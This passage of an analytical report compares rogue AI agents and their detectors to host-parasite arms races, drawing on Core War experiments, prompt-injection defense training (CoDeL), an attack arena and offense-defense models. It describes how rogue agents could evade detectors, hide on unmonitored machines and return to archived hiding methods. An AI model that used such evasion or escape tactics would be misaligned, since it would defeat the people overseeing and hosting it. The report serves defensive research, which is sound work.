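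Each side also affects how fast the other evolves. Kashiwagi and Yomo's phage accumulated mutations 3.4 times as fast as phages that were given unevolved bacteria each day. *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* reports a similar effect in *P. fluorescens* and its phage. Rogue agents might therefore change faster against active defenders than tests against a fixed detector would suggest. Leaving the detector unchanged would not help defenders, since the agents would need to get past it only once.

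Migration can also supply new variation. Penczykowski and colleagues report that parasites tend to be better adapted to local hosts when they spread more widely than the hosts do, because migrants bring in new types for selection to act on. But more diversity can constrain an arms race, as Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) report in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* for bacteria that faced two phage genotypes instead of one.

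How much a defense weakens the defender depends on what the attacker targets. Jdeed and colleagues describe an experiment with six phages that attack *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some attach to pili, the hair-like structures that help the bacterium move, and others to molecules in its outer membrane. A bacterium can escape the first group by growing fewer pili, but it then moves less well. That group produced fluctuating selection, while the phages that targeted membrane molecules produced an arms race. Laboratory tests can miss such disadvantages. Dennehy describes a plant bacterium that lost its pili without any measurable disadvantage in culture, though in the wild it needs them to hold on to leaves.

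Failure can also harm one side more than the other. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life–dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, but a fox that loses misses a meal and can try again. If other things are equal, selection on rabbits to escape is therefore stronger than selection on foxes to catch them. Other factors often differ, though. For example, a rabbit population with little variation in speed would evolve slowly even if foxes ate many of them.

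The Red King effect, in which the species that evolves more slowly can do better, gives defenders no reason to adapt slowly. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann derived it in 2003 for mutualism, in which two species benefit from cooperating but compete over how to divide the benefit. The faster species may adapt by accepting a smaller share, which leaves more for the slower one. Defenders and rogue agents have no such benefit to divide.

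### How a host could escape the cycle

Someone outside the contest can sometimes end it. Anzia and Rabajante (2018), in *Antibiotic-driven escape of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics*, model two types of host and two types of parasite, with each parasite type attacking one host type. Without treatment, the types keep replacing one another as the most common. They then add a drug that reduces the parasites' reproduction. If the drug is effective enough and treatment is never interrupted, the parasites die out and the hosts settle at a stable number.

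The required effectiveness follows from the equation for parasite growth. If *H* is the number of hosts of the type a parasite attacks, ξ (xi) its maximum growth rate, *d* its death rate and *E* the effectiveness of the drug, its net growth rate is:

ξ × *H*/(1 + *H*) × (1 − *E*) − *d*

When hosts are plentiful, *H*/(1 + *H*) is close to 1, and the parasite declines if the drug's effectiveness, *E*, is greater than 1 − *d*/ξ. With ξ = 5 and *d* = 0.05, the drug has to be about 99 per cent effective, which is close to what Anzia and Rabajante find in their simulations. If *d* is 1, the threshold falls to 80 per cent, and the parasites die out at 86.5 per cent, one of the levels the researchers tested. The hosts escape the cycle when parasite growth falls below zero. In Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation, a hunted population shrinks under the same condition.

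The cycle continues under weaker treatment. *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* finds that cycles persist best at intermediate rates of parasite death, in simulations with up to 20 types on each side. Parasites that die too slowly overwhelm the hosts, and those that die too fast exert little selection on them.

Anzia and Rabajante also warn against stopping treatment early. In their simulations, host numbers collapse when treatment ends, and they conclude that treatment which cannot continue is riskier for the hosts than no treatment. This result is less secure than the threshold, because the simulated parasites can recover from any number above zero, however small, whereas the last few real parasites might die out by chance. The model also favours treatment by assuming that the parasites never evolve resistance to the drug, so the escape depends on a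 control to which they cannot adapt.

### Rogue agents as parasites and as prey

A rogue agent on a hijacked computer would be like a parasite, because it uses resources that belong to someone else. In relation to defenders, it would be more like a bacterium attacked by phages, because defenders destroy the agents they catch. The second comparison is more worrying for defenders because bacteria often win. An agent may be able to hide by dropping a feature that gives it away, while defenders have to find another feature to look for.

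Defenders have an advantage over phages because they don't starve when they catch nothing. They can keep searching and improving their detectors when rogue agents are rare. Whether they do depends partly on money. A hosting company loses little by missing an agent, but an agent may lose everything if it is found, so the life–dinner principle favours the agents. But people, unlike natural selection, can respond to a danger before it harms them.

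One of the largest differences from biology is that both sides can plan. A host population cannot evolve a defense against a parasite that does not exist yet, but defenders can build test agents, see which ones their detectors miss, and fix the detectors before any such agent escapes. The estimate that two independent changes would arise together in an agent about once in 100 million agent-days was based on random changes, but an agent that understood why it needed both could make them on the same day.

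Resistance in a wild population spreads only as fast as resistant individuals reproduce, whereas defenders can send a new detection rule to every machine they manage within hours. Agents can share methods of hiding too, and biological generation times do not indicate which side would benefit more from faster sharing. If defenders all install the same detector, they also become something like a common host type, because an agent that evades it can operate on all of their machines. Using different detectors in different places would reduce this risk, but some places would then have worse ones.

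Defenders can also change the environment of the contest. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, found that phages were more likely to die out when resources were low or when the researchers kept the populations well mixed. The nearest equivalent for defenders would be making stolen computing power scarcer, which would slow the agents' reproduction and make it harder for them to sustain any method of hiding that uses a lot of resources. But the experiment does not show that scarcity would work against rogue agents, because the phages that died out were hunters as well as parasites, and rogue agents are only parasites. The argument for restricting computing power rests on the growth equation instead.

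Despite all these differences, the drawbacks of maintaining a defence still matter. An old detection rule is easy to store, but running it adds false alarms. Suppose each rule wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent workloads, independently of the others. Fifty rules together would flag about 4.9 per cent, or some 490,000 of the 10 million workloads in the earlier example. Defenders would have a strong reason to retire rules that no longer caught anything, and agents that those rules used to catch could then return. This is fluctuating selection in software, and it could happen even if both sides kept every version they had ever made.

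Archives of old hiding methods would make the cycle faster. In the hypothetical host population, parasite a needed several rounds to recover after it became rare, because it could multiply only from the few that remained. Agents that kept notes on old methods could go back to one as soon as it worked again. Defenders could turn an old rule back on just as quickly, but only if they noticed that the old method had returned. They could check for this with little computing power by running retired rules on a small random sample of workloads.

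The experiment with pili also suggests that detectors should target things an agent needs to do in order to run or spread, such as moving a large set of model weights to a new machine. The agent may then have to grow more slowly to avoid detection. But innocent customers move large files too, so such detectors may produce more false alarms.

Biology gives no reason to expect a stalemate between defenders and rogue agents. In the wild, biologists study pairs in which neither side has wiped out the other, which makes lasting contests look more typical than they are. In the laboratory, where researchers can watch from the start, many contests end with one side extinct. But unlike an extinct parasite, rogue agents could return after defenders had eradicated them.

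The time-shift method may carry over to rogue AI better than any particular result, because software can be stored exactly and run again years later. In an isolated environment, defenders could test current detectors against stored agents from earlier incidents, and old detectors against current agents. If new detectors caught old agents reliably while old detectors missed new ones, the contest would look like an arms race. If new detectors began to miss old agents, defenders would be losing protection they once had. Nobody has such a series of rogue agents to test, but researchers can already run comparable tests on evolved programs, such as those that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory in the game Core War.

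## Experiments in which programs and language models adapt to each other

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In Digital Red Queen, published by Sakana AI and MIT in January 2026, a language model writes the warriors and revises them over many rounds. Other researchers in 2026 let attacking and defending language models adapt to each other, or improved an agent together with the program that scores it. None of these experiments includes a population being hunted, but some measure how badly a defense fails when only the attacker adapts and how well it holds when both sides do.

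### Digital Red Queen

A Core War battle takes place in a ring of 8,000 memory cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior has at most 100 instructions and starts at a random position, at least 100 cells from any other. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, for up to 80,000 steps. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own. A warrior loses a process when that process executes a particular kind of instruction, and it is eliminated when it has no processes left. Human players have written warriors that scatter such instructions through memory, copy themselves to many places, or search for opponents before attacking.

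A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over its length, and the surviving warriors share the points for each step. If one of two warriors crashes the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating rivals sooner. Kumar and colleagues average each result over 20 battles with different starting positions.

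The algorithm works in rounds:

1. A run starts with a single warrior. In the main experiment, a human had written it.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the algorithm tests each against the starting warrior. It groups them by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group as material for further changes.
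3. The best warrior at the end of the round becomes its champion.
4. In the next round, candidates fight the starting warrior and the first champion in the same battle. Each later round adds another champion to the opposition, and the old champions never change.

The team made 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. It reports 1,920 sets of grouped warriors, one per round, which implies 20 rounds per run. Candidates faced only the latest champion in some runs and up to the last ten in others.

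For comparison, the researchers also evolved warriors against each of 294 human warriors separately, keeping the opponent fixed. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but the average specialist managed only 27.9 per cent. A collection of defenses could likewise seem more complete than it is if defenders counted a known agent as covered whenever any one detector caught it.

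Warriors became more general when they evolved against a changing series of opponents. Kumar and colleagues define a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it beats or ties in one-on-one matches. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when candidates faced only the latest champion. One evolved warrior reached 84.5 per cent, but the team chose it as an example of a strong performer, so it is weak evidence of the typical result.

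The champions of independent runs also came to behave more alike. Their scores against the human warriors varied less from run to run as the rounds went on, while their source code remained as varied. The effect was weak and appeared only in data combined from many runs. If rogue agents converged in the same way, detectors that respond to what agents do would work better on new lineages than detectors that recognize their code. Code would still be worth inspecting, because in a test a simple statistical model given only a warrior's code accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in generality.

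Two other results are relevant to rogue agents that defenders are trying to eliminate. The best warriors tended to run many processes at once, which makes them hard to eliminate because an opponent has to stop all of them. And when the algorithm kept only the best candidate, instead of the best of each kind, it found worse champions, especially in later rounds. Variation helped the warriors keep adapting, as it would help a population of rogue agents.

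### Why past opponents reduce cycles

Kumar and colleagues count a cycle whenever three warriors beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Lengthening the history from one champion to ten reduced cycles by 77 per cent.

Suppose the strategies are rock, paper and scissors. If a new warrior has to beat only the latest champion, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock replaces scissors, which returns the run to where it started. If the new warrior has to face all three, bringing back rock gains nothing, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper. Improving then requires a strategy that does better against the whole set.

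A long history of opponents also slows change. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each new champion alters the contest less than the one before. Kumar and colleagues suggest this partly explains why behavior changes more slowly as each run goes on.

The drop in cycles suggests that defenders could make fluctuating selection less likely by testing each new detector against stored agents from every earlier incident. Because the drop came from a choice the researchers made, it does not show that contests between AI agents naturally become arms races.

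In *Import AI 440*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects the world to come to look much like Core War, with millions of AI agents improving through competition in fields from cybersecurity to economics. Digital Red Queen is simpler because it evolves one warrior at a time against opponents that can no longer adapt. Kumar and colleagues leave simultaneous adaptation in large populations to future work. The warriors also all have the same aim, unlike defenders and rogue agents, whose aims differ.

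### Training a defender against an attacker that adapts

CoDeL uses separate roles to train AI agents to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads while doing its job. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first show in *CODEL* that a fixed set of attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. They rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand to make them less conspicuous, without changing their goals. The attacks' success rate rose from 8 to 54 per cent against one existing defense, from 6 to 21 per cent against another, and from 15 to 33 per cent against a third.

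In CoDeL, the attacker is a search program that uses the language model GLM-5.2 to write attacks. It records whether each attack succeeded and how long the agent took to start serving the attacker's goal, and it keeps these records from round to round. The defender is a much smaller model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each round, training adjusts the defender using the attacks that succeeded. The defender gains 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying one out. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

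The researchers then held one side fixed at a time:

| Which side adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

A fixed defender stopped nearly three-quarters of attacks at first but only about a third after the attacker adapted. When both sides adapted, the attack success rate fell to about a ninth of its initial level over ten rounds, so the defender gained on the attacker, unlike in a Red Queen stalemate, where neither side gains.

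The defender trained against a fixed set of attacks learned to stop only that set. It seems to have done even better during training, where attack success fell to 4.5 per cent within three rounds, but it then had little left to learn. On the study's main test, 9.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.2 per cent against the defender trained against an adapting attacker.

Yang and colleagues also tested the trained defender, without further training, on two sets of attacks that adjust to whatever defense they face. Attacks succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time in one set and 12.4 per cent in the other, about two to three times the 4.2 per cent on the main test. The best of the three rival defenses did worse on both sets, letting through 18.9 and 17.5 per cent of attacks. The defense carries over to unfamiliar attacks, though both sets use the same simulated environment in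 which the defender trained. An attacker that can keep trying needs only one success, and if attempts were independent, ten of them at 8.1 per cent would give a 57 per cent chance of at least one.

The defender achieved this without refusing more ordinary work. With no attack present, it completed 77.9 per cent of its tasks, up from 63.2 per cent before training.

However, the experiment favors the defender in two ways. Training changes the defender's weights, while the attacker's model stays the same and only its search records grow. More importantly, a judge identifies every successful attack, and the defender trains on those attacks. Defenders searching for rogue agents would have no such judge, because the agents they most need to learn from are those they have not found. Rogue agents would also have poorer information. CoDeL gives both sides good feedback, and nobody has tested which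 side would be weakened more without that feedback.

### Separating the defense's work from the target's

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena in which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a chatbot that holds invented secrets. In each round, the attacker sends a message, the defender can block it, rewrite it or filter the reply, and a language model judges the outcome. Both sides can receive written hints based on earlier rounds, but they can ignore these hints, and no model's weights change. This is a much weaker form of adaptation than CoDeL's training.

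The published experiment tested one attacker against two defense designs, each running on a large and a small model. Each pairing lasted 30 rounds. The attacker succeeded in at most 3.3 per cent of rounds against the more elaborate defense. It succeeded in between zero and 70 per cent of rounds against the minimal defense running on the small model, depending on which of four models served as the chatbot. The chatbot's tendency to refuse mattered more than the defense's design or its model.

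An ordinary success count can therefore overstate how well a defense works. In one run, the minimal defense had a perfect record without blocking anything, because the chatbot refused all 30 attacks by itself. Shen and colleagues report a separate rate that counts only the rounds in which the defense blocked or filtered something, and in that run it was zero. Defenders of real networks could likewise overestimate their detectors if a rogue population shrank because its hosting money ran out or owners replaced their machines. To avoid this, they would need to record why each agent stopped.

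When a defense blocks an attack, the arena still generates the chatbot's reply and scores it, without delivering it, to measure how strong the attack was. A similar test for rogue agents would run a captured agent in isolation to see whether it could have copied itself. The results would distinguish detectors that catch capable agents from those that catch only weak ones.

Shen and colleagues report ACEA's results only as totals for whole runs, so the results don't show how success changes as the two sides adapt. Single runs are also unreliable. In three repeats of one pairing, the attacker succeeded in 20, 0 and 20 per cent of rounds. If each round had an independent 13.3 per cent chance of success, the average across the three runs, only about one 30-round run in 70 would have no successes. The runs may therefore differ by more than chance, in which case repeating a short run would be more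 informative than extending it.

### Evaluators that keep up with the agents they score

A defender's detector resembles the test that scores a self-improving agent. Such an agent edits its own code, and a search program keeps the versions that score well. Once the candidates all score about equally well on a fixed test, their scores no longer show which changes are improvements. In July 2026, Cambridge researchers announced the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that also improves the evaluator.

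*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into periods and keeps the evaluator fixed within each. At the end of a period, the current evaluator and its challengers judge a set of examples with known answers. The system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy instead of raw scores. If an evaluator gets *S* examples right and *F* wrong, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. An evaluator that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly would get about 64 per cent, and one that judged 80 of 100 correctly would get about 73 per cent. The second would win despite its lower raw score because it was tested on more examples.

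When a new evaluator wins, the system erases the scores the old one gave. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed, so the better evaluator had little influence. Defenders face the same issue when they install a better detector, because the old one has already cleared many workloads. If they don't recheck those workloads, any rogue agents the old detector missed will stay cleared.

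Rechecking all earlier results after each replacement takes a lot of computation, so the system makes replacements at increasingly long intervals. If each interval is twice as long as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeat checks, compared with about 500,000 if it rechecked all earlier results after every evaluation. Lengthening the intervals would work badly for defenders, because the detector would stay fixed for longer and longer while the agents kept adapting.

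The approach produced both large and small gains. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the new system's best AI writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator. However, individual reviewers accepted between 5 and 86 per cent of the best writer's papers. In mathematics, the best proof writer had a higher average score than a hand-designed pipeline but produced fewer complete proofs.

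The result most relevant to detection concerns a reviewer that was too lenient towards AI-written papers. This reviewer, from the fixed-evaluator search, accepted them up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it accepted only 32 per cent of the test papers, whereas the human decisions accepted half. If its reported accuracy of 80 per cent refers to the same papers, it wrongly rejected about 38 per cent of the good ones. Training a detector on the agents it missed could raise false alarms in the same way, and a cloud provider could not tolerate a rate close to that.

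The agent and its evaluator also work together, unlike rogue agents and defenders. They share code, and in one coding experiment 90 per cent of the accepted edits changed parts that both used. The known answers come from outside the contest. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, acknowledge that these answers keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what they can measure. Defenders would need confirmed examples of rogue agents for the same purpose, and most available examples would be agents that earlier detectors had caught. The researchers have so far made only short runs, and the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary.

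### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Models on the two sides | Reproduction | Removal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Red Queen (Kumar and colleagues) | The same model writes every new warrior | Warriors can copy themselves during a battle, but the model writes the next generation | Warriors can crash in battle, but champions stay on as opponents | No innocent programs |
| CoDeL (Yang and colleagues) | A large attacker and a small defender | None | The search gives failed attacks lower priority | Measured through ordinary tasks |
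| ACEA (Shen and colleagues) | Large and small defenders against one attacker | None | None | Attacks only |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob and colleagues) | Agent and evaluator develop together from shared code | The search program chooses which agents to copy and edit | The system erases scores but keeps the agents | Measured through rejected papers |

CoDeL is the only experiment in which two opposed sides both demonstrably adapt, but the two sides use unequal models. An equal contest would give both sides the same model, computing budget and kind of learning. Tests that use one model in both roles help to show which side gains more from a better model, but they don't meet this standard because neither side adapts.

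None of these experiments has real stakes, since nobody is harmed when a warrior loses and the chatbot's secrets are invented. This makes the experiments safe, but it also removes the delays that allowed the July attack to continue while people decided whether an alert justified stopping valuable work.

The largest gap is that no experiment combines reproduction with removal. When an attack fails in CoDeL, the attacker loses one attempt, and the search can try something similar straight away. A rogue agent that fails to evade defenders may be removed before it can make more copies. Without reproduction and removal, an experiment can measure how often attacks succeed but cannot show whether a population grows, dies out or settles at an endemic level.

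### A safe experiment with a hunted population

Researchers could fill most of these gaps in a simulated network. Like Core War, it would use an artificial language that no real computer runs, so an evolved program could not work outside the simulator. Most of the simulated machines would run innocent programs, but some would host programs that can copy themselves and pass on notes and changes to their code. Detectors would receive only partial traces of what each program did, and every shutdown of an innocent program would use up part of the defenders' budget.

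Language models would revise both the programs and the detectors between simulated days. The first runs would give both sides the same model and the same number of revisions, and later runs would give one side an advantage. Defenders would learn only about the programs they had caught, while a referee kept a full record of births, removals and their causes. Some runs would freeze one side, as CoDeL does. Others could delay removals by a few days to imitate slow human decisions.

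Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose a similar contest between populations of attacks and defenses, though they have not run it with language models. They would score each candidate against the whole opposing population, so that it could not win by specializing against one rival, and would measure false refusals separately. To measure the pressure on each side, they would compare its performance against a cooperative opponent with its performance against one that has coevolved with it. For a population of rogue agents, this could be the difference between its growth when nobody removes agents and its growth against adapted defenders.

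Such a contest would take a lot of computation if every match needed a language model, because a hundred attackers and a hundred defenders make 10,000 pairings in each generation. In the simulated network, the models would only write revisions, and the matches would take little computation. Researchers could therefore save both sides at 20 points in the contest and test all 400 combinations to see whether new detectors still caught old agents.

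Researchers would need the largest number of innocent programs to measure rare false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000, they would have to test it on about 300,000 innocent programs without a single false alarm. They could spread these programs over the many runs they would need anyway to separate real effects from chance.

The simulation could show whether defenders who keep a population small while both sides adapt lose control when their updates come late, and how much delay they can tolerate. It would not give a removal rate for the real internet, because its machines, traces and costs would be invented. Even in an artificial language, the most successful programs might give people ideas for evading real detectors. Raj and Deb recommend restricting access to evolved attackers and publishing how well the defenses worked, but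 not the attacks themselves.

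## How offense and defense change when both sides search harder

If better AI helps rogue agents find more ways into computers and helps defenders close more of them, the two improvements may not cancel out. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why, using models of the offense-defense balance, which is how effective a given investment in attack is against a given investment in defense. In these models, the balance shifts as both investments grow, even if they stay equal.

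### Why growing investment can favor each side in turn

A contest success function gives the result that an attacker can expect from any pair of investments. If *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's, and *S* a measure of the attacker's success, then:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Success could mean the territory captured or the number of secret software flaws an attacker holds. Investment can mean money or capability, so a better search tool counts as a larger investment even if it costs no more.

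Garfinkel and Dafoe use this function to measure the balance in two ways. They either fix the ratio of the two investments and calculate how well the attacker does, or fix a level of success and calculate how much the attacker must invest to reach it. The ratio an attacker needs can change as the defender invests more. For example, invaders can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Some older definitions treated the balance as one constant ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses would need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

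Their model of a ground invasion shows how the advantage can shift from the invader to the defenders once both sides have enough troops. Suppose an invader can attack at ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and needs more than twice the defenders' strength to break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. With one unit of troops on each side, the invader puts everything at one point and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, it attacks at two points and gets 1.2 units through. But with five units each, the defenders have half a unit at every point, and no invading troops get through.

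At low levels, extra troops help the invader because it can concentrate them where the defenders are thin, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. At high levels the defenders have enough troops everywhere, which they call defensive saturation. They show that this pattern follows under four conditions:

- An attack fails at any point that the defender covers fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
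- With less investment, the attacker can find a poorly covered point.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at some point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and 10 per cent of interceptors miss, doubling the number of both from 100 to 200 raises the number of missiles that get through from 10 to 20. More investment by both sides then keeps favoring the attacker.

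### The search for software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race to find such flaws under three assumptions. The flaws that one side finds tell you nothing about which ones the other side finds, nobody adds new flaws during the race, and each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. If there are *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

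E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)]/*N*

The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. With 20 flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 1.8 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, five if each finds ten, and 0.95 if each finds 19. The effort needed to attack follows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs only a fifth of the defender's effort when the defender has found ten flaws, but has to find all 20 flaws when the defender has found 19.

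Often a rogue agent would need only one way in. Suppose each side independently finds each of the 20 flaws with probability *x*. Any given flaw is then a zero-day with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and the attacker holds at least one with probability:

1 − [1 − *x*(1 − *x*)]^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
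| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If attackers improve equally, defenders who find 90 per cent of the flaws are no safer than defenders who find 10 per cent. Most of the benefit of searching harder comes between 95 and 99 per cent. Larger systems are harder to protect: with 200 flaws instead of 20, the attacker would have an 86 per cent chance of holding a zero-day even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws.

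The independence assumption matters a lot because two sides that use similar AI models may find similar flaws. If each side still finds half of the 20 flaws, but the defender finds 90 per cent of those the attacker finds rather than half, the attacker's chance of holding a zero-day falls from 99.7 to 64 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may well increase this overlap, which would help defenders.

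*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a superior defensive agent blocks a million methods of attack and an inferior attacker knows only a thousand. The attacker succeeds if any one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the million were 99.9 per cent of all possible methods, and the attacker drew its thousand at random, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of success. But if weaker agents find only the easy methods, which stronger agents also find, the attacker would have no chance. Nobody knows which case better describes agents built on current models.

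### Agents looking for a way in, and defenders looking for agents

The zero-day model applies fairly directly to rogue agents looking for systems to enter, except that they don't depend on any one target. Suppose 100 organizations each have 20 flaws of their own, and both sides find 99 per cent of them. About 18 of the organizations would still have an opening. Agents that could identify those organizations would target them, but agents that had to try organizations at random would fail far more often than when 85 of the 100 were open, and their population would grow more slowly or shrink.

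Once an agent is inside, defenders search for it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers may need only one critical flaw, but completing an attack usually takes several actions, and each one gives defenders a chance to detect them. Lohn notes that an intruder that wants to stay may also have to break in again each time defenders expel it.

An individual agent has to escape notice every time it does something that could give it away, which reverses the usual asymmetry between attacker and defender. But as with repeated searches, the population needs only one agent to survive.

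Both sides would also search for hiding places, such as machines that no detector covers. The 20-flaw calculation also applies to hiding places, since agents are safest in those they have found and defenders have missed. Moderate improvements in search on both sides could therefore help hidden agents, while very large ones could help defenders.

However, monitoring a hiding place is less decisive than patching a flaw. A working patch closes the flaw to every agent, but a detector can miss an agent on a machine it monitors, or staff can dismiss a correct alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. If defenders missed 10 per cent of agents however much they invested, the hunt would be more like missile defense, and ten times as many agents would leave ten times as many survivors.

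*Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) reports that the share of breaches that took organizations months or more to detect fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2016 to about 25 per cent in 2020. Healey suspects that much of this improvement came from the rise of ransomware, since criminals who lock a victim's files have to make themselves known to get paid. A rogue agent whose only goal was to keep running would have no such reason to reveal itself.

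### Whether defenders can reach saturation

Defenders cannot get close to finding every flaw in their software if programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws, faster than new ones appear. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models a pool of undiscovered flaws that new code keeps refilling. Suppose a company's software gains ten flaws a month and its defenders find a tenth of the undiscovered ones each month. The pool settles at 100 flaws. If AI doubles the defenders' rate of discovery, the pool shrinks to 50 but never empties.

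Faster discovery also creates a temporary backlog of repairs. If the company's staff can fix 12 flaws a month, the backlog grows to about 25 known flaws over eight months and takes about two years to clear. It never clears if programmers, working faster with AI, start adding more than 12 flaws a month. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the problem as especially acute in open-source software, where AI can multiply the reports, good and bad, without giving maintainers more time or money to deal with them.

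Competitors in an AI competition run by DARPA, an American defense research agency, also found more flaws than they fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that they found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. If attackers independently found 77 per cent of 20 such flaws, they could expect to have about 3.5 that defenders had missed and another 2.5 that defenders had found but not patched, for a total of about six they could use.

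Attackers can exploit known flaws too. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Healey reports research in which defenders gain ground just after a patch appears but then lose momentum, so attackers regain the advantage in the long run.

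Cosandal and colleagues model what happens while a flaw stays open. Attackers exploit it and leave, but those who are active attract others, much as agents might by sharing a discovery. Let λ be the rate at which each active attacker attracts another, and θ the rate at which each exploits the flaw and leaves, so the group grows at a rate of λ − θ. New flaws arrive at a rate of γ, defenders discover each flaw at a rate of δ, and they can repair flaws at a rate of μ. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if:

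λ − θ < δ  and  λ − θ < μ − γ

In their example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have 0.20 of spare repair capacity. Each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. The team then doubles the rate at which attackers move to a flaw and the rates at which defenders discover and repair flaws. Attackers still leave at the old rate, so their growth rate rises from 0.15 to 0.55, above the defenders' new discovery rate of 0.50. The expected number of exploits becomes infinite because a few flaws stay undiscovered long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. In reality, the number of vulnerable machines would limit the number of exploits.

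This striking result depends on which rates AI speeds up. The last two rows of the table apply the paper's formula to cases it does not report:

| What doubles | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| Attraction of attackers, discovery and repair | Infinite |
| Also the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave | About 7 |
| Also the arrival of new flaws | 34 |

When all the rates double, events happen twice as fast but the number of exploits stays the same. A forecast that "both sides improve equally" is therefore too vague to determine who benefits. The rates in the example are illustrative, so the table cannot show which row is closest to reality.

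Saturation also fails if defenders cannot reach some of the systems. Suppose two of the 20 flaws are in software that nobody maintains. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker's chance of holding a usable one is 99.99 per cent instead of 18 per cent, and searching elsewhere would not help. Monitoring has similar gaps. According to Lohn, defenders can choose to observe almost anything on their networks, but there is usually too much to observe all of it, and smaller organizations can't afford staff to monitor their networks 24 hours a day.

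Defenders who can't close every opening can still limit how far agents spread. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, with settings not calibrated to any real organization. In a network where a few hubs have most of the connections, doubling repair capacity reduced compromise more than weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent did, and doing both worked best. These results do not support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that isolating systems can do more than faster repair in such networks.

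### Which other asymmetries would apply to rogue agents

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers:

| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They determine the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can make systems resilient | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their networks | They choose when to strike |
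| They can provide local computing resources | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers | Defenders need their systems to stay reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Many systems repeat the same weaknesses |
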